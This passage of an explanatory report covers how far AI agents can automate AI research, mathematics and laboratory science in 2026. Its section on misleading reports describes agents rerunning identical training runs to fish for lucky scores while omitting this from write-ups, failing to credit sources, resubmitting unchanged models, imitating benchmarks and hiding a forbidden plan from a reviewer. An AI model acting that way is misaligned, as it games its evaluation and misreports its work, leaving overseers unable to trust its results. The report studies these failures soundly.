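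InnovationEval sets a high bar, however, because most research ideas fail and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. It also had no comparison group of human researchers working on the same task with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, so it can't show how the agents compare with a typical researcher. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its performance.

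### Research with a score to improve

Agents do far better when they can measure their own progress. The most striking example used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had failed both shadow evaluations.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The behaviours included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote down a method before testing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores. A shared forum and leaderboard let the agents build on each other's work.

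For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose benchmark score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The evaluators also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

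For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of them. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

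Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of that advantage is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on general abilities, so the human results were easy to beat.

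A second, fairer comparison was between 30 further runs that started from the researchers' ideas and 30 in which agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. On problems like these, agents don't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to begin. They also cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received.

The method may also work on larger models. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The data raised that version's score on an automated test of the same ten problems to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

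Opus 4.8 thus succeeded when a leaderboard showed whether each change had helped, but failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as good evidence. Chen and colleagues' agents could also make many failed attempts, because each took only about half an hour of training. People had already chosen the problems and built the benchmarks.

Agents have also succeeded outside alignment on tasks with a fixed score. The company Prime Intellect has used agents in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, with some runs lasting eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list the company's work among cases where agents have beaten a human baseline.

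In FrontierML, a recent benchmark that covers more of the work, agents have 12 hours and powerful chips to develop their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested on the benchmark's 25 problems fell short of the target. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, did better with more computing power and data. Limited resources therefore explain part of the shortfall.

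Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab, released in December, consists of 29 tasks from the daily work of a company that builds language models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that the best agent, running Fable 5.2, reached the standard of a human expert on only 3.4% of its attempts. An attempt below that standard could still be useful to someone willing to finish the work, but the result suggests that agents struggle with more than open-ended questions.

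### Misleading reports

An agent that often failed would still be useful if it reported its failures accurately, because people could ignore the bad results. The write-ups in InnovationEval did not do this reliably. When Sol and Fable 5 couldn't find a real improvement, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect.

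Both models noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

The reports also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Astra's report didn't credit SDPO as the source of its method, although the agent had searched the code it was given for that name. According to Owen and Bye, the reports were not directly untrue. A reader would have had to examine the runs to discover the problem.

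Chen and colleagues found the same trick in their own experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the final results depended on cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

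How often agents misreport their work varies widely between experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluations. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. ScientistTwo reduced errors with a similar step that compared each paper's description with the code. The two disagreed in 11 of 49 papers before this step and in none afterwards.

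Careful checking can therefore remove many false claims, but it works best when there is a record to check against. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research where neither people nor agents can easily recognize a mistake. A team could then become confident that a new model was safe because nobody had noticed an error in the argument for its safety, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone.

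### Better scaffolds and newer models

Some of the failures look easy to fix with a better scaffold. A few lines of code could count a paper's pages or stop an agent from finishing with money left in its budget.

Kirgis and colleagues tried the second of these when they repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If Sol stopped early, the scaffold sent it a new review and made it continue. Sol then used up its $3,000 too fast, in just over two days. It spent most of the money on trying out hypotheses and left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

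Sol did better than the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But it still ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions and made no new contribution. A different model and scaffold had reproduced nearly all the earlier failures.

The researchers also asked Fable 5 to improve their original scaffold after reading the logs of trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had drawn large conclusions from small experiments. More reasoning did help, since in trial runs with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

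Scaffolds seem to matter more when agents have a score to improve. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing the initial literature review lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

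Newer models are more likely to change the verdict. Yamada and colleagues found that the newer the underlying model, the higher their AI reviewer rated The AI Scientist's papers. Kirgis and colleagues had also cited the fact that models such as Opus 4.8 didn't improve at Earthborne Rangers, but the newest models do. An agent that learns from failed attempts might recognize sooner that a research project needs a fresh start.

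The shadow evaluations did not test these models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with more papers and with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have stronger successors. In other tests, the successors have shown little sign that they can complete a project unaided. Astra's best result on InnovationEval depended on a method it had probably memorized. Fable 5.2 rarely reached the expert standard on Meta's tasks, and neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra did work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee.

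## What AI proofs in mathematics show about originality

AI agents have struggled with research projects that a program can't score, but AI has settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades. Mathematicians still argue about how original these results are. A system trained on human writing might produce ideas nobody had written down, or only rearrange what people had already thought.

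In 2025, Live Science quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asking whether any AI system had ever produced something interesting that mathematicians didn't already know. He answered no. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. Buzzard called it "a big day" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

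### Before the wave

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, was an earlier way to get new mathematics from language models. A person writes a program that scores candidate answers. The model rewrites the code that generates the candidates, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. By November 2025, mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems.

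AlphaEvolve could improve only what a program could score, such as an arrangement of points. It could find a better arrangement but couldn't prove that an arrangement was the best possible. The models of 2026 write general proofs and don't need a new scoring program for each problem.

### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. At that rate, 64 would be solved in a full year, compared with four in the best earlier year. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

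djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which measures fame more than difficulty or importance. AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems, because solving one makes news. The count therefore probably overstates how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. It also leaves out any work that doesn't start from a precise question.

A count of successes also doesn't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is unusual because outsiders know roughly how many problems the company tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI lists 63% of these as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model attempted.

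The success rate was lower still in a controlled test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose the 68 for interest and difficulty. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a proof that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, would accept. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The test used only problems that were still open in August, after AI had solved some of the easier ones.

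### An operator with no invariant subspace

On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which turn one vector (here, a list of numbers) into another and respect addition and scaling. One such operator doubles the first number in every pair and leaves the second unchanged. It sends every point on the horizontal axis to a point on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace.

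Every operator on lists of complex numbers with a fixed, finite length keeps at least one line in place like this. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

The open question was whether something similar holds for infinitely long lists. The precise version uses a Hilbert space, such as the space of all lists whose squared entries have a finite sum. The operator must be bounded, meaning it never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences, and must be larger than the zero vector alone but smaller than the whole space. One such operator moves every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. Lists that begin with 0 still begin with 0 afterwards,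 so they form an invariant subspace.

The smallest closed invariant subspace containing a nonzero vector consists of all linear combinations of that vector and the results of repeatedly applying the operator to it, along with the limits of those combinations. A counterexample is an operator with no invariant subspace of the required kind, so this subspace must be the entire space for every nonzero starting vector.

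Claude's paper constructs an operator on a Hilbert space that has no invariant subspace, so the answer to the question of whether every such operator has one is no. Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar operators in the 1980s, but only for Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. In 2023 Enflo posted a 13-page paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, said Enflo's paper might complete the solution to a problem more than half a century old.

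People had chosen the question long before Claude answered it, and Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem* had already translated it into Lean. An internal version of Claude found the construction and the proof. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

The website Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the formal proof from its source files, and three separate checkers accepted it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the easier case of Banach spaces. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof no longer passed. The proof's conclusion contradicts Enflo's 2023 paper.

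### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps around from 2 to 0. The rules are that *b* is one more than *a*, *c* is one more than *b*, and *c* equals *a*. If *a* is 0, then *b* must be 1 and *c* must be 2, which breaks the last rule. No choice of values satisfies more than two of the three rules.

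If some choice of values satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. This method fails once even a few rules conflict. Khot conjectured that, for any small fraction ε and enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some choice satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no choice satisfies more than ε of them. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this task would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

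The conjecture matters because it limits what fast algorithms can guarantee on many practical problems. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless all those other problems turn out to be easy too.

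OpenAI published its model's proof and a formal version in Lean in the October release. Such proofs need a construction, a recipe for turning any case of a known hard problem into one of these puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She knows which constructions people had tried, so her opinion is better evidence of originality than the problem's fame.

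It is harder to tell how much help the model had. OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But the company published the prompts for only ten results, as Leech and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't see whether the other prompts contained mathematical hints.

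### Why cheap checking matters

Lean is a programming language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Writing such proofs used to be very slow, because mathematicians skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of results that nobody has entered into Lean. Mathematicians expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished it in 11 days and proved 30,300 theorems in the process.

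With a cheap checker, even a very unreliable prover is useful. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

On average, five of the 5,000 attempts would be correct, but someone has to find them. A careful reviewer who wrongly accepted 1% of the faulty proofs would accept about 50 of them along with the five correct ones, so about ten of every eleven accepted proofs would be wrong. A formal checker would reject all the faulty proofs.

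The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but runs of the same model tend to fail in the same places. If a problem needs an idea that the model never produces, even five million attempts will not solve it.

Some results are easy to check without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that a map made of polynomials never sends two different points to the same place if it passes a certain test. To refute it, someone only has to give a map that passes the test and two different points that it sends to the same place. Ordinary algebra software can confirm both quickly. Other people had verified Alpöge's counterexample by the next morning.

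Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, is at the other extreme. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which controls how evenly prime numbers are spread. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

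Even so, Lean guarantees only the statement its user gave it to check, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Lean* (2026) explains. That is why the auditors of the invariant subspace proof spent so much effort on the definitions. Proofs without a formal version still need human readers. Only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and by 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

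### Whether the results come down to search

A sceptic could say that AI succeeds by generating huge numbers of candidates and using a checker to find one that works. This method would suit counterexamples especially well, because a single object can disprove a conjecture. If AI worked mainly this way, counterexamples should make up a larger share of its results than of human results.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

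This doesn't rule out search in a broader sense, since a model can also search through possible proofs. Counterexamples can also be very different achievements. A program that tested enough polynomials could in principle find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by chance. It couldn't identify an operator without invariant subspaces this way, because proving that an operator has none requires an argument that covers infinitely many starting vectors.

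The amount of computing used is stronger evidence against blind search. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in the October release took very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 of computing. A 1,000-token proof with only two plausible options for each token has about 10^301 possible versions. No model could find the right one in 20 million tokens unless it was very good at choosing promising steps. Mathematicians search too, and much of what they call insight is the ability to judge where to search.

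### New ideas and new combinations

Some of the results clearly combine existing work. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could show only that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Claude raised that to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of research with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic acknowledges that the result draws on this work but considers the decisive step to be Claude's choice to treat an entire space of functions at once.

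Other results used a known technique where nobody had expected it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick in two problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and he calls both solutions deeply creative. The trick was already Sauer's, but he also mentions the common saying that mathematicians use the same few tricks again and again. A standard of originality that excludes these solutions would therefore exclude much of human mathematics.

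The model also avoided an approach on which mathematicians had been stuck. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They could have extended that result to fractions by describing the whole numbers with a particular kind of formula about fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula.

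One practical sign of a new idea is that other people can use it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a model's counterexample to Erdős' unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model, not tuned for mathematics, produced the proof without human input.

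It is still hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the training data. Terence Tao, whose lecture Adamczewski and Bloom cite, lists this among the gaps in the evidence. A model might copy a forgotten solution, combine known methods or do something in between. A model is unlikely to have copied its solution to the Unique Games Conjecture, because specialists had looked for a proof for more than two decades. Together with Moshkovitz's verdict, this is good evidence that a system trained on human work can produce new mathematical ideas.

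### Choosing questions and building theories

People had posed all of these problems, and most were famous because generations of mathematicians had thought them worth solving. An AI mathematician working alone would have to find problems worth solving itself.

A race involving elliptic curves shows how AI can do very well at a task without answering the larger question behind it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A line through two solutions whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions usually meets the curve at a third such solution, so a few can generate many more. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate all the others.

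In September, Claude broke the record for the highest known rank of a curve within days, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. It found curves of rank 30 and 31, whereas the previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon.

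*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for elliptic curves with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Neither AI nor people have yet determined whether ranks have a maximum, so AI's failure to settle that question is only weak evidence of a lasting limit.

Building a theory is harder to judge than breaking a record. Around 1830 Évariste Galois used groups, a way of describing symmetry, to explain why some equations have no general formula for their solutions. Groups later became central to much of mathematics and physics, but people took decades to realize how useful they were. Mathematicians have praised the 2026 results for their solutions and constructions, but it is too early to know whether any will lead to a theory.

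### Consequences for the three views

Clark, who expects the gap to close soon, accepted in May that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. If Moshkovitz is right, that was out of date by October, at least in mathematics. This strengthens the claim that existing methods can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show that they work equally well where results are hard to check. Clark had allowed that mathematics might be an exception.

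The proofs refute the claim that a model trained on text can only repeat or blend what it has read, which is the strongest version of the view that current systems lack something essential. They hardly affect the claim that models learn inefficiently, because models like these have read far more mathematics than any person could, and Chollet would count that knowledge against their intelligence. The proofs also didn't require a model to remember anything from one problem to the next. Patel fully accepts the results but still thinks models have not shown they can ask deep new questions.

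Training models to find correct answers in mathematics seems to have been enough to produce solutions that experts call creative. Narayanan, who expects automation to be slow, suggested that AI creativity was a long way off because developers have no clear test of creativity to train on, but in mathematics they may not have needed one.

His claim that AI's effects will be slow holds up much better. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. Human understanding could therefore become the next bottleneck. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's invariant subspace paper for human readers within days, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 50,000 times as long.

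## How far laboratory science can be automated

Unlike a mathematician with a proof checker, a chemist or biologist has to make something, wait and then measure it. AI now does much of the reasoning involved in some experiments, and robots do the physical work in a few laboratories, but people still choose the subject and usually the question.

### The experimental loop

To test a hypothesis, for example that a drug kills leukaemia cells, a laboratory researcher first writes a protocol. This lists the exact steps, such as how many cells to put in each dish, which doses to add and how long to wait. Someone then carries out the steps and measures the result, which guides the next experiment.

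Some AI systems only propose hypotheses and experiments, while others analyse data or write scientific software. In a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what the robots do next. A laboratory can use robots without being self-driving. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) puts a machine that replays a fixed protocol at level 1 of its autonomy scale. To reach level 3, a system must physically carry out experiments and use the feedback to change later decisions.

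Closed loops are older than language models. In the 2000s, Ross King's group built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of brewer's yeast. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King, who also wrote *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Adam could work only on the kind of problem its builders had encoded, while systems built on language models can start from a question in plain English.

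### AI that proposes experiments

Google's Co-Scientist leaves all the bench work to people. A scientist types in a research goal, and several agents running on Google's Gemini models write hypotheses, criticize them and enter them in a tournament. A model judges which of two hypotheses is better, and the winner gains rating points, as in chess. Other agents then rework the best ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings kept rising as the system ran.

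Those ratings come from AI judges, and human experts were less impressed. On 11 problems, the experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia and picked five to test. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The most potent, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of four types of leukaemia cell. In an earlier clinical trial, however, it had done little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

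The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had yet tested against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. However, two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would harm the control cells first. The researchers also didn't compare these drugs with ones that oncologists had picked without AI, so the success rates don't show how much Co-Scientist added.

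Co-Scientist's best-confirmed hypothesis explains how pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria. A research group had already worked this out but hadn't published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's, which was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into different bacteria. The group's experiments therefore confirmed the hypothesis independently, but people chose the question knowing it had an answer.

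### AI that analyses the results

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, automates more of the research cycle. In a test on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, it read 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and chose to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of the treatments it suggested, and Robin analysed the data. One drug worked, so Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second list of drugs. The best of the ten drugs tested from that list was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

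FutureHouse slightly overstates Robin's autonomy when it calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025). People chose the disease and decided how many drugs to test. Robin proposed a material to feed the cells, and people replaced it with beads that were easier to get. They also did all the bench work, and experts had to write careful instructions for the data analysis.

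The analysis was uncertain. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Another account gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold. The result can depend on which signals an analyst attributes to single living cells rather than to clumps, dead cells or debris. Robin can therefore run its analysis ten times and look for a consensus, though all ten runs could share a mistake.

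FutureHouse later added tests on human retinal cells. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, its researchers told The Scientist that the discovery was promising but not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famously surprising move. Nobody knows yet whether ripasudil helps patients with this disease.

Edison Scientific's Kosmos works only with existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and for up to 12 hours Kosmos alternates between analysing the data, reading papers and forming new hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports:

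| Type of statement | Share that experts found accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

The percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, 11 of them accurate. With so few interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Still, the result fits the evidence from AI research, where agents can run an analysis but often misjudge what it means.

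Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did research that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues got 4.1 months by counting the papers Kosmos read and the analyses it ran. Both figures probably overstate the time saved, because an experienced researcher might skip many of those papers and analyses, and someone still has to find the false statements.

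Three of Kosmos's seven highlighted findings reproduced existing work. In one, it correctly identified how brain chemistry changes in mice when cooling protects them from brain injury. It also tried to rule out a rival explanation, but that required knowing how fast the brain was producing each chemical, and the data included only the amount present at one moment. Kosmos had no way to request the measurement it needed.

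Google's Empirical Research Assistant (ERA) writes scientific software. Like AlphaEvolve, it produces many versions of a program and builds on those that score best. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes tests on combining gene data from different batches of cells and forecasting COVID-19 hospitalizations. The forecasts covered past periods, so a program could compare them with what had happened. ERA got quick feedback because other people had already done the slow work of collecting the data. *Nature* published the work in 2026, but Ying (2026), in *The AI scientist arrives*, warns that systems like this still make silent errors and produce results that can't be reproduced.

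### Laboratories run by robots

The simplest of the new self-driving laboratories, described in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), uses a robot to mix dyes until they match the colour spectrum of a target mixture. The robot ran six series of 48 tests in just over 24 hours without human help, or about one test every five minutes. A language model needed fewer tests than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment, but six series are too few to show how large the advantage is. People had defined the goal and the measure of success.

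Chemists have also given agents some control over less predictable work. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent choose measurements, interpret them and flag failed experiments. Chemists confirmed its interpretations. The agent had to stay within limits set by people, and it needed authorization for any action that would change the equipment's state.

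A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closer to choosing its own questions. King's team built it by connecting language models to Eve, the successor to Adam. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system received information about yeast's genome, metabolism and earlier studies, then identified promising questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. People chose yeast as the subject, and King says scientists are still essential for setting priorities and judging the wider significance of results. The university's announcement doesn't mention replication by another laboratory.

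Companies are also building automated laboratories. In Riddle's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo Bioworks shows NPR a room where robots have replaced the lab benches. She says she was surprised when she first saw a lab notebook entry written by a model. But each of these laboratories can handle only certain materials and procedures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a highly integrated laboratory may be limited to a narrow range of physical tasks, while a more dexterous one can be hard to connect to an AI agent.

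### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders that might be useful in products such as batteries. Robots mix the ingredients, bake them and examine the resulting powder with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether A-Lab had identified them correctly.

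A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Each crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, and software compares the resulting pattern with the one predicted for the intended material. But crystals with similar arrangements of atoms can produce very similar patterns, and a baked powder may contain several compounds. A good match therefore doesn't prove that the powder is the intended material.

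Szymanski and colleagues later checked the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. In their *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science.

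A-Lab was right about most of its products, but it also counted some successes that its measurements couldn't establish. In a closed loop, such a mistake can affect later experiments. If the AI records a failed recipe as a success, it may stop looking for a better one and use the failed recipe as a model for the next material. A different kind of measurement, such as a chemical analysis, would be more likely to reveal the mistake than more experiments with the same instrument.

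### The cost of physical feedback

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik describes each biomedical test as "slow, costly, and partially informative". An AI system therefore has to choose its experiments carefully. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for the choice, which in simplified notation is:

score = expected benefit + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

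The system runs the experiment with the highest score. Information is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, and η, λ and κ are the weights on information, cost and risk. The formula doesn't determine these weights, so someone has to decide how much money or risk a piece of knowledge is worth.

The noisier the measurements, the more of them an experiment needs to detect an effect. Suppose a drug increases a cell activity by 10%, but measurements of identical dishes have a standard deviation of 20%. With three treated and three untreated dishes, the standard error of the difference is 20% × √(2/3), or about 16%, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to 5% would take 32 dishes in each group.

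Waiting for a test result is often a bigger problem than the price of the test. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose at which a drug works. Each test takes two weeks and uses $500 of materials, and running the laboratory costs $2,000 a week. For simplicity, assume each test correctly shows whether a dose works.

| Plan | Time | Total cost | Remaining uncertainty, as a share of the dose range |
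|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, one after another | 200 weeks | $450,000 | Practically none |
| 100 tests at once | 2 weeks | $54,000 | 1/101 |
| 7 tests, one after another | 14 weeks | $31,500 | 1/128 |
| 2 rounds of 10 tests | 4 weeks | $18,000 | 1/121 |

The 100 sequential tests take nearly four years. Running them all at once takes two weeks but requires equipment for 100 tests, and no result can be used to choose the next dose. Seven sequential tests are slightly more precise than 100 parallel ones because each can halve the remaining range. Two rounds of ten parallel tests are nearly as precise as the seven sequential tests, much faster, and the cheapest of the four options. The first round's ten doses divide the range into 11 parts, and the second round divides the part containing the answer into 11 again.

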